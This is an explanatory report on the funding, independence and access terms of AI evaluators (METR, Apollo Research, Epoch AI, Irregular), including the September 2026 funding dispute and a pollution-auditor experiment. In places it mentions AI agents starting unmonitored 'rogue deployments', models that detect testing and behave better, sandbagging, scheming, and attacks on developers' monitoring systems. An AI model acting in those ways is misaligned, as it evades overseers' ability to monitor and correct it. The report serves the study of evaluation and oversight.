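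According to its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, Open Philanthropy granted Apollo $1,535,480 in June 2023, about a month after Apollo's announcement. The grant was for research on whether models are aligned and safe, with a focus on detecting deception and on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further $2,178,700 for general support, bringing the total to $3,714,180. By then it described Apollo as an organization that develops evaluations and listed capability evaluations first among Apollo's priorities, ahead of interpretability.

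That change could mean that Apollo moved towards what its funder wanted, but it could equally mean that its evaluations had gone better than its interpretability research, or that a different member of staff wrote the description. General support doesn't tie a recipient to a topic, which counts slightly against the idea that the funder ordered the change. Open Philanthropy was also funding other kinds of safety research. It recommended $1,557,000 to Timaeus, which uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how training shapes a model. Apollo's founders, who had backgrounds in alignment research, therefore didn't face a donor that would pay only for tests.

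When one grantmaker supplies much of a field's money, its preferences can still shape the field without anyone giving an order, because researchers learn which proposals succeed and write more like them. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

### The dispute of September 2026

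On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as a possible embedded evaluator. Two days later Bass (2026), a Substack author, posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and demanded a congressional investigation. The post drew nearly five million views, according to Protos. The next day the New York Post reported on METR's roots in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and whose members have long worried about AI. A repost of the article, *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), keeps its mocking tone. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, also questioned METR's independence, according to Infobae.

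Bass's argument starts with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz put his Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, the foundation he runs with his wife, Cari Tuna. Bass claimed that this stock had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He also claimed that Good Ventures was the "overwhelming" funder of a network that included METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. He concluded that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success and was "on Anthropic's payroll".

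METR tells its critics that it takes no money from developers or their employees, and that funders do not choose its projects. Moskovitz replied that the foundation held all the shares and that he did not personally benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, wrote that his organization had not received the shares. The table compares the main claims with the available records.

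| Claim | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic stock** | Moskovitz confirmed it. | Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lumps private investments together and does not name Anthropic. |
| **The stock is worth over $7 billion** | 0.8% of $965 billion is $7.7 billion. | Forbes gave 0.8% as an upper limit. The actual holding is not in the filing. |
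| **Good Ventures' money sustains METR** | Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. | METR's list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy, under its old name or its new one. |
| **METR is on Anthropic's payroll** | Anthropic gives METR access and free tokens. | Any payment. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. |

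Bass's growth figure mostly follows from Anthropic's valuation. Fortune (2025) put the company at $60 billion in February 2025, and 0.8% of that is $480 million, close to his starting point. The claim about the foundation's portfolio is harder to check. Good Ventures reported assets of $10.1 billion, and $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock would be 76% of the portfolio if that total included it, or 43% if the stock came on top.

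The evidence linking Good Ventures to METR is weak. Protos found two awards to Tarbell, worth $3.7 million together, in Coefficient Giving's archive, but it reported none to METR. Good Ventures' money might still reach METR through a pooled fund. In a footnote to its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy also listed three sets of tasks, including METR's, that the British and American AI safety institutes had used on new models. It listed them to show that tests funded under its earlier call had proved useful, but it did not name a grant or a recipient. These leads are worth following, but they don't establish that METR depends on the foundation. Bass's phrase about the payroll would fit Accenture better, since Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded work, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

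The critics' claims about personal ties were better supported. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was helping to run it when it recommended the grants to the Alignment Research Center. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Some of METR's staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Infobae nevertheless concluded that there was no evidence that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions.

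METR's own answer also has gaps. METR says it has never taken company money, but it allowed some gifts from employees before banning them, so such gifts may have paid for earlier work. METR chooses its own projects, but donors still decide whether a project like Canary gets funded.

If Bass were right about every link, METR would have a financial reason to go easy on Anthropic, which would be a serious problem for its independence. But METR would have that reason whether it took up measurement because alignment is hard or because money was available, so the links are almost no evidence of which motive it had (the likelihood ratio is about 1).

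METR's findings are a better test of the charge of bias. Bass's theory predicts loud warnings about AI in general and gentle treatment of Anthropic in particular. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI. METR showed Anthropic no visible favour in at least these two cases. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report in another review but affirmed that the risk was low. A captured reviewer might well write that, but so would an honest one if the risk was low. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* raises the concern, unrelated to donors, that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who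 reviews them.

The ties show that money for measuring AI was available in METR's social circle. People who feared advanced AI invested early in Anthropic, funded safety research and worked alongside the researchers who became evaluators. This makes the opportunity explanation possible but not more likely than the alternative, because a community with these fears would also produce difficulty-driven evaluators.

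Anthropic employees' donations may soon provide better evidence. Transformer expects them to favour evaluation, alignment research and pragmatic policy work over groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. If billions of dollars become available for evaluation, and an organization switches to it from other safety research without changing its view of alignment, that would be a fairly clear case of an opportunity-driven strategy. This test largely doesn't apply to METR, because it refuses the money.

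## Judging a refusal or acceptance of developer payment

METR and Apollo Research both worry that people will lose control of advanced AI, but they have opposite rules about developers' money. METR takes no compensation for assessing a company's models or safety claims, while Apollo asks the company to pay the market price. Since the same worry can evidently lead to either rule, an outsider can learn little from a refusal or an acceptance without knowing what the rule covers, what it leaves out and why the organization adopted it.

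### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR applies its rule to all work it classes as risk assessment: tests of individual models, reviews of developers' own risk reports, and two longer exercises in 2026. Between March 2023 and September 2026, it published 15 reports on particular models, 12 of which it marks as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download. METR tested those without the companies' involvement.

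METR gives two main reasons for relying on independent funding. The funding lets it pursue the research directions it finds most promising, and it helps keep the research accurate. The second reason concerns reliability, but the first bears on motive. Customers pay for the tests they want, so an evaluator that relies on fees tends to do more of those tests. One that refuses fees in order to choose its own subjects is trying to keep customers from influencing that choice. This counts a little against the commercial version of the opportunity explanation, though donors could still influence what the evaluator studies.

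The rule concerns money, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI have all given METR access and tokens. METR calls its free tokens "significant" and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. The practice is old, since *Clarifying METR's auditing role* already mentions computing credits that companies gave to support evaluation research.

Whether free tokens benefit METR financially depends on how it uses them. If Anthropic supplies tokens for Claude and METR uses them to test Claude, they resemble the sample a manufacturer sends to a test laboratory, which does not make the laboratory richer. If METR uses them to write its own software, it saves money, and the developer has in effect covered part of its running costs. METR's description of how it uses the tokens allows for both. The Indian Express says METR gets free computing credits "in exchange for helping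 to test their models".

This support is hard to value. Suppose METR used tokens with a list price of $3 million in one year. If it would otherwise have bought them all, the gift was worth $3 million to it. If it would have bought only a third of them and run fewer tests, the gift saved it $1 million and let it run extra tests it would not have paid for at list price. In either case, the tokens probably cost the developer less than $3 million to provide. METR's funding statement gives no dollar figure for the tokens, so readers can't tell how large the exception is.

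Donors have committed around $71 million to METR, so it could probably buy the tokens itself, but nobody sells access to unreleased models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with non-public information about how the companies use them. Any of the four could refuse access next time. An evaluator that wants access again has a reason to keep developers happy, even if it never charges them.

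METR still found that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing. So depending on its hosts for access did not stop METR from publishing a finding they can't have enjoyed. But as METR summarized it, the finding concerned AI companies in general, and a company may mind that less than a finding about itself alone.

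The developers need METR too. Its best-known chart shows the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores. A company that wants its new model on the chart has a reason to grant access, which gives METR some bargaining power. METR also has a non-financial conflict of interest, because its influence depends partly on having the latest models to measure. Its conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure for conflicts it can't remove, so individual assessments are the place to look for them.

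### Why Apollo charges

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) contains the opposite rule. Apollo generally asks the organizations it works for to pay fair market value, within four limits:

- It refuses contingent fees, meaning payment that depends on what it finds.
- It refuses grants and investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so their money can reach it only through the evaluation contracts.
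- It keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organization out of that organization's evaluation.
- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

Apollo accepts developer payment because it wants evaluation to grow into a working industry, modelled on larger and older ones, in which evaluators earn a fair fee. It treats this arrangement as provisional until the field reaches an "ideal state" in which other mechanisms may be promising.

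Evaluators have other reasons to charge developers. When donors pay for tests of a rich company's product, they subsidize the company. Fee income also grows with the number of tests, which donations don't automatically do. And evaluators that work for free may make it harder for others to charge enough to do the job properly. Apollo says it wants to prevent a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality, though it doesn't name free testing as a cause.

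The limits work best together. Without the ban on grants, a developer could pay a modest fixed fee and then follow a favorable report with a generous research grant. The market-value standard helps prevent developers from hiding a similar gift in a payment far above the usual price. But the standard is loose, because the field has so few buyers and sellers that nobody can look up the usual price.

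None of the four limits applies to the next contract, so an evaluator whose fee for the current test is fixed can still lose money by reporting an unwelcome finding. Suppose a developer pays $1 million a year and would normally stay for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that customer by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.20 × $5 million = $1 million, or one year's fee.

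Charging fees fits the opportunity explanation slightly better than the difficulty explanation. But Apollo doesn't accept investment from the companies it evaluates, which rules out some of the richest potential backers in AI. An organization that cared only about income would be reluctant to do that, though a commercial evaluator might do it to protect its credibility.

### Apollo becomes a company

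On 20 January 2026, less than two months after publishing this policy, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). It said that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It also argued that safety research and tools were far behind what the risks required, and that catching up would take a much larger organization. It expected AI safety to become a large market and intended to help shape it.

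The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round. Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and several others joined, and investors offered more money than Apollo took. No frontier developer appears among the investors, which is consistent with Apollo's policy. But any of the funds might own stock in a developer, and an outsider would have to trace those holdings as they would a donor's wealth.

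Apollo assigned its monitoring tools to a separate team. Its researchers continue to evaluate models and study scheming, and philanthropy still pays for part of the research and governance work. Apollo had an outside firm value the nonprofit's intellectual property and bought it at that price. Without that payment, investors would have received for free what donors had paid to create.

To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved some board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about fast AI progress. Mission directors hold one of the three current seats and will hold two if the board grows to six, so the other directors can outvote them. Apollo mentioned no veto, though it said it was working on further safeguards.

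The demand argument and the scale argument imply different behaviour if customers disappeared while Apollo stayed just as worried. An organization that believed in scale would look for donors or governments to fund its growth, while one that followed demand would shrink or sell something else. Apollo has done neither, so the evidence has to come from smaller signs.

One question is whether Apollo could have grown as a nonprofit. METR's $71 million shows that donors will fund a large evaluator, which weakens the claim that an evaluator needs investors to grow large. But METR announced that sum seven months after Apollo's decision, and Apollo's known grants from Open Philanthropy came to only $3.7 million. So in January 2026 it was reasonable to think that donors would not pay for a much bigger Apollo.

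Apollo's choice of product is less informative about its motives. Apollo says it picks problems whose solutions should carry over to much more capable AI, and tools for controlling coding agents fit that description. They also make commercial sense, because companies already use such agents heavily. Turning down a profitable product unrelated to loss of control would reveal more.

Apollo has also continued work that its customers might not like. On 30 September 2026 it published an account of Senate testimony in which its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are becoming less effective. The next day it argued that evaluators need lasting, deep access to developers to study scheming. A company that had shifted to serving demand might have said less, though both messages would also increase the need for what Apollo sells.

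Apollo's legal form and product look at least partly driven by opportunity, since Apollo gave demand as a reason for the change. Its belief that the problem needs a larger organization is a plausible second reason, but an outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered while customers and investors are both plentiful.

### Epoch AI and Irregular

Some organizations charge developers without claiming to fear AI. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, takes no position on whether that progress is good, and its staff disagree about it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid or joint work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including evaluations of Google DeepMind and xAI models. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its clients, and it puts any profit into public research. Before taking on a project, it asks whether it will have full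 editorial independence over what it publishes.

Epoch lists its larger donations with dates and amounts, so most of its income is easy to check. Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. But Epoch lists no amounts for its work with developers, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its income comes from them. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which ties it to the industry in a way that no rule about fees would cover.

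The problem with Epoch AI's best-known commission, FrontierMath, was the late disclosure of OpenAI's involvement. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has access to the solutions except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still completing. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December.

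OpenAI then advertised o3's score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* noted that the first four versions of Epoch's paper had not mentioned the company's support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post claimed that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch, whose contract had allowed it to tell them, admitted mistakes. It promised to inform future contributors before they take part and to publicly disclose sponsors and their access to data.

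OpenAI's access to the solutions doesn't show that it misused them, and the 50 withheld solutions let Epoch test for misuse. The problem was that readers of the o3 score had only just learned who paid for the test and didn't yet know who owned it. Neither a market price nor a ban on contingent fees would have prevented this. Epoch seems to have had the idea before it looked for money, which doesn't fit the usual suspicion about motive. It already had a pilot, funded by the investor Nat Friedman, and approached several possible funders before OpenAI paid for the full benchmark.

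Irregular, the security company that tests models for hacking ability, depends on venture capital. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million and reached "millions" in annual revenue. Calcalist reports that Sequoia put $30 million into the first of two rounds, and that the second, of about $50 million, followed a few weeks later. It also reports that Irregular has contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* adds that OpenAI has cited the company's evaluations in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's tests and risks.

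Developers are Irregular's customers, but investors have probably put in several times its yearly revenue. Irregular doesn't say how much each developer pays. Its investors will want sales to grow. Irregular also designs defences, so a worrying test result may bring it more work. An evaluator can therefore be tempted both to flatter its customers and to report worrying results.

Irregular's contracts show that leading developers will pay for evaluation, so METR's refusal to accept developer payment probably costs it some income.

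| | From frontier developers | Other money | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR** | Access and free tokens | Donations and a small government contract | What the tokens are worth |
| **Apollo Research** | Fees at market value | Investors and some philanthropy | How much each developer pays |
| **Epoch AI** | Payment for particular projects | Mostly donations | How much each developer pays |
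| **Irregular** | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | $80 million from investors | How revenue divides among customers |

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some of the clearest evidence of how payment affects an auditor's findings comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the state's environmental regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

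Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an auditor the plant chooses and pays. The auditor visits three times a year, samples the air and water, and reports to the plant and the regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

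The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
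- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the second measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they put 73% of readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, where a plant attracts less attention than if it seemed suspiciously clean. They put only 7% above the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, they found 19% of readings just under the limit and 59% above it.

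The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less common, a fall of 23 percentage points, but did not end them. Auditors in the new system still put 39% of airborne particle readings just under the limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it directly. The owners' skills and reasons for entering auditing were the same in both cases, so the reports changed because the incentives were different. Knowing that a developer pays an evaluator therefore helps an outsider judge how far to trust its findings, even if it reveals little about why the evaluator measures AI.

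Plants also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor can take higher pay and still report inaccurately if nobody checks the readings. Plants that can still choose their auditor will look for a lenient one, even when a central pool pays.

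### How far the comparison carries to AI

METR's refusal of fees removes the client's payment, which was only one part of the Gujarat package. The table compares the arrangements.

| | New system in Gujarat | METR's partnerships | Apollo's contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor** | Researchers, at random | The developer and METR, by agreement | The developer and Apollo, by agreement |
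| **Who pays** | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Donors, while developers supply tokens | The developer, at market value |
| **Who checks the result** | Colleges, which measure 20% of readings again | Nobody at random | Nobody at random |
| **What accuracy brings** | Higher pay | A better reputation | A better reputation, and perhaps more customers |

A developer that can choose its evaluator can favour a lenient one without paying anyone. METR is therefore still exposed to one of the pressures that corrupted the Gujarat audits, though in a weaker form, because losing an invitation doesn't directly cut its income. Apollo is exposed to the same pressure and also risks losing its next fee. Its ban on contingent fees rules out explicit deals like those in Gujarat, where a plant paid for a report with agreed contents.

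Other differences favour the AI evaluators. Gujarat's auditors were obscure firms that competed on price and sent their reports to a regulator that barely read them. METR and Apollo publish much of their work under their own names, and other researchers look for errors in it. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation gives better incentives in markets with few auditors, but add that recent American experience suggests even there it is not enough without oversight. They cite a study that compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

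AI evaluators also have less reason to lie outright. A plant in Gujarat needed a figure below a legal limit, and an auditor could simply write down a false one. Most AI tests have no legal pass mark, so a biased evaluator would be more likely to choose an easier test, stop looking for problems too soon or soften the summary. The experiment did not measure that kind of bias, so its 80% figure can't be used to estimate how much less biased AI evaluation would become if developers stopped paying for it.

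An AI evaluation is also harder to check than a chimney emissions test. A second laboratory can sample the same chimney ten days later and expect roughly comparable readings. The result of an AI test depends on how skilfully the evaluator draws out the model's abilities, so two honest evaluators can disagree. The second evaluator also needs access to the same version of the model, which only the developer can grant before release. Both METR and Irregular examined OpenAI's GPT-5, but METR studied its ability to act autonomously and Irregular specializes in security, so neither could check the other's results.

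The finding about the audit firms that worked under both systems carries over best to AI evaluation. Those firms reported in line with their incentives, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI researchers to behave differently.

### Questions to ask of a payment rule

1. Does the rule cover the whole organization or only some of its work? Apollo wrote its policy before it announced a product, and the policy does not mention sales of monitoring tools to companies that it evaluates. American law restricts what else financial auditors may sell to their clients for this reason.
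2. What does the organization accept apart from money? An evaluator that uses free tokens could publish their approximate value and the share that went on work other than testing the giver's models.
3. How much of its income would it lose if its largest developer left? A fixed fee offers little protection if that customer pays half the salaries.
4. Can the developer replace the evaluator after a bad report? A contract for several years, or one that a third party assigns, makes this harder.
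5. Who decides what becomes public, and when? The answer should cover the existence of the payment as well as the results, because OpenAI's permission was what delayed the news about FrontierMath.
6. Can anyone else repeat the test? An evaluator can help by keeping its tasks and records in a form that a second team could use.
7. What has the rule cost the organization? A refusal says more if developers have actually offered money, and an acceptance says less if nobody else would have paid.
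8. What would make the organization drop the rule? Apollo regards its fees as suited to an immature field. If pooled funding for evaluations appears and Apollo turns it down in order to keep charging developers directly, that would be stronger evidence of an opportunity-driven strategy than the fees are now. For METR, the comparable event would be a collapse in donations followed by a price list.

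## Judging unpaid testing and limited access

A developer that pays an evaluator nothing still decides when testing starts, which model the evaluator sees and often what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator that charges no fees can therefore still lose its access. METR has accepted several short access windows, which an evaluator motivated by the difficulty of the work should be less willing to do.

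### The terms of an access window

Six terms decide how much an evaluator can learn and how much of it reaches the public:

- Length: evaluators have had anything from less than a week to more than 20 working days before a release. They need the time to design tests for the particular model, fix faults and run the tests again.
- Model version: developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. An evaluator that tests an early checkpoint may be describing a weaker model than the one the public gets.
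- View of the reasoning: many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps can help an evaluator catch a model that is underperforming on purpose.
- Confidentiality: a nondisclosure agreement may cover the evaluator's own results as well as the developer's secrets.
- Approval: the developer may have the right to stop a report, or only to black out certain passages.
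- Withdrawal: the developer may be free to end the arrangement partway through, with or without the public learning of it.

Under the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), an assessor's results on an unreleased model and the terms of the contract both count as OpenAI's confidential information. The assessor needs written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy review gives the developer an opening to argue about conclusions, because honest researchers often disagree about what an AI test means.

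One excerpt exempts noncommercial research on a version OpenAI has released publicly. An evaluator that failed to get approval could repeat its tests after the release and publish those results instead. But the warning would come late, and the evaluator still couldn't reveal what the earlier version had done.

OpenAI says that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors and that some decline. METR says it accepts no compensation, so it turns down a real offer, at least from OpenAI. But METR does use free tokens, and OpenAI counts free model use as a form of compensation.

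### From GPT-4 to o3

METR did its first tests, on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, on poor terms. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, and did not let the team fine-tune any of them. The released model could work with longer texts and solved some problems better, which mattered for the abilities the team was testing. The team worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect the release.

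METR later wrote that people should not think of it as having audited either model. It called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations and said it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. The word "audit" made METR sound more official than it was, so an organization looking for customers would have had some reason not to correct it. But the correction also protected METR from blame if either model turned out to be dangerous, so it is only mild evidence that METR acted from conviction.

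Later testing periods were still short. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 and could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Small adjustments kept improving its performance, and many remaining failures looked fixable. In February 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release. In April it tested o3 and o4-mini in what it called a "relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It tried only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and expected that more effort would bring out higher performance.

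A short testing window tends to make a model look less capable than it is. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may only have needed better instructions. A rushed test therefore gives a lower limit on ability, while anyone arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper limit. Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of tasks after one week of adjustments and 45% after three weeks, and its developer has promised extra precautions at 40%. An evaluator who reported after one week would conclude that the model didn't need the precautions, even though two more weeks of work would have shown that it did.

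METR publicly drew a similar conclusion about the kind of test it was best known for. It wrote alongside the o3 results that testing abilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". It had already published an essay in January 2025 on why models can be dangerous before anyone releases them.

OpenAI also controlled one of the main places where people read about such tests, its system cards. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in these cards "where possible and relevant", and it named METR and Apollo Research among those testers.

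### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR got better terms in early 2026. The assessment window for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* ran for four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the companies' internal use of AI, so no release date limited the work.

METR could read the raw chains of thought of the companies' internal models. It wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report last and sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments.

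No company could veto the public report. METR called this "a meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. But the companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to point out a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgment was subjective. The public report therefore omits, without a note, some interesting details that supported its main claims.

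A company could also leave unannounced at any time before it approved the disclosure of its information. If five companies had joined and the one with the most alarming private report had left, readers would see the other four and get too favourable a picture of the industry, without knowing that one had left. The right to leave can also put pressure on an evaluator even if no company uses it.

METR acknowledged this kind of pressure. Its work depends on good relations with companies, and it said this influenced the design of the process, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stood by its conclusions and asked for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments.

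These concessions are weak evidence of why METR measures AI, since an evaluator with either motive could accept them. The admission is slightly better evidence of conviction, because it gave METR's critics an argument they could not otherwise have documented.

### Tests that no developer arranged

Of the 12 partnership reports that METR lists, seven cover only OpenAI's models, three cover only Anthropic's, and two cover both. Google and Meta joined the Frontier Risk Report, but none of the 12 covers their models. The three reports without company involvement cover DeepSeek's models and Qwen, and date from February, March and June 2025.

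When an evaluator tests a model that anyone can download, the developer can't shorten the testing period, demand secrecy or block the report. The evaluator can also train the model further to see what else it could do. But the test comes too late for a warning to delay the release, and the evaluator learns nothing about how the developer trained the model or uses it internally.

Such tests show that METR will do some work that earns it no goodwill from a developer, which counts slightly against the idea that it tests whatever companies offer. However, downloadable models are also the easiest to obtain, and DeepSeek attracted enormous attention in early 2025, so an opportunistic evaluator would have wanted to test them too. The ratio of 12 to 3 is even weaker evidence, because the most capable models were mostly not available to download, and people who fear those models have the best reason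 to examine them before release.

An unwelcome finding about a partner is more informative. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. METR thought a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access to its systems. METR kept its access after publicly criticizing Anthropic, though one case can't show what other developers would do.

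### The ControlAI adviser's critique

In 2026 an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argued that donors should stop funding evaluators. The essay, *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, is aimed mainly at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

The adviser complained that evaluators use donations and taxes to test rich companies' products for free, while the companies give up almost nothing in return. The companies decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. According to the adviser, insiders said privately that they could not publicly criticize AI companies without losing access to the companies' models. The adviser also argued that, because many people have worked for both evaluators and developers, evaluators may be reluctant to criticize friends or possible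 future employers.

The essay also criticizes the purpose of testing. In its published plan for how audits would reduce risk, Apollo assumed that regulations would require outside audits and action on worrying results. The adviser replied that no such regulation existed and that, as far as the adviser knew, no outside evaluation had ever blocked or delayed a model. The adviser also objected that evaluators let companies continue until someone proves that a particular system is dangerous. The adviser thinks companies should have to prove that their work is safe, because leading experts have already warned of extinction.

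The point about free testing applies to METR but not to Apollo, which charges for its evaluations. The claim about losing access comes from anonymous insiders, and METR's review of Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of that claim. The adviser also has a stake, because the essay recommends ControlAI as a better use of the money.

There is good support for a milder claim, that evaluators can criticize developers and still hold back somewhat to protect future access. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the work took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. The investigators said that the report left out nothing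 important to their conclusions except what they had marked as redacted. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted it.

Several people replied to the adviser on the forum LessWrong. One called regulation a chicken-and-egg problem, because lawmakers find it hard to require a test before anyone has worked out how to conduct it. Another argued that once evaluators and their methods exist, a law only has to make voluntary testing compulsory. Others pointed to existing regulation, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. One commenter compared AI with medicine, where American drug makers came to carry the burden of proof only after decades of weaker laws and a public disaster. The same commenter thought that experts will inevitably move between a small industry and its overseers,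 and that critics should judge evaluators by their actions.

The argument that testing now helps prepare for later laws answers the charge that testing is useless without them, but evaluators would still depend on developers for access. The argument also fits both motives, since compulsory testing would give evaluators more work. A commenter who partly agreed with the adviser raised a different problem, which is that an honest report that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe may make people complacent, and they may later wish someone had pushed them harder to prepare.

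### Embedded evaluators

Proposals in autumn 2026 aimed to improve evaluators' access. On 29 September, Apollo Research argued that no test of a finished model could have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It said evaluators would need access equivalent to an employee's. The next day, Apollo proposed that evaluators assess specific safety claims and report on them publicly.

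Another reason Apollo Research wanted more than longer access to a finished model is that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. A deceptive model could therefore pass every test and act differently in use. Apollo wants evaluators to see more than a model's answers, and has also proposed that outsiders examine the training runs in which scheming might emerge. Developers could do this themselves, but Apollo argues that detecting scheming takes expertise that developers don't need for their products and that evaluators could share across many companies.

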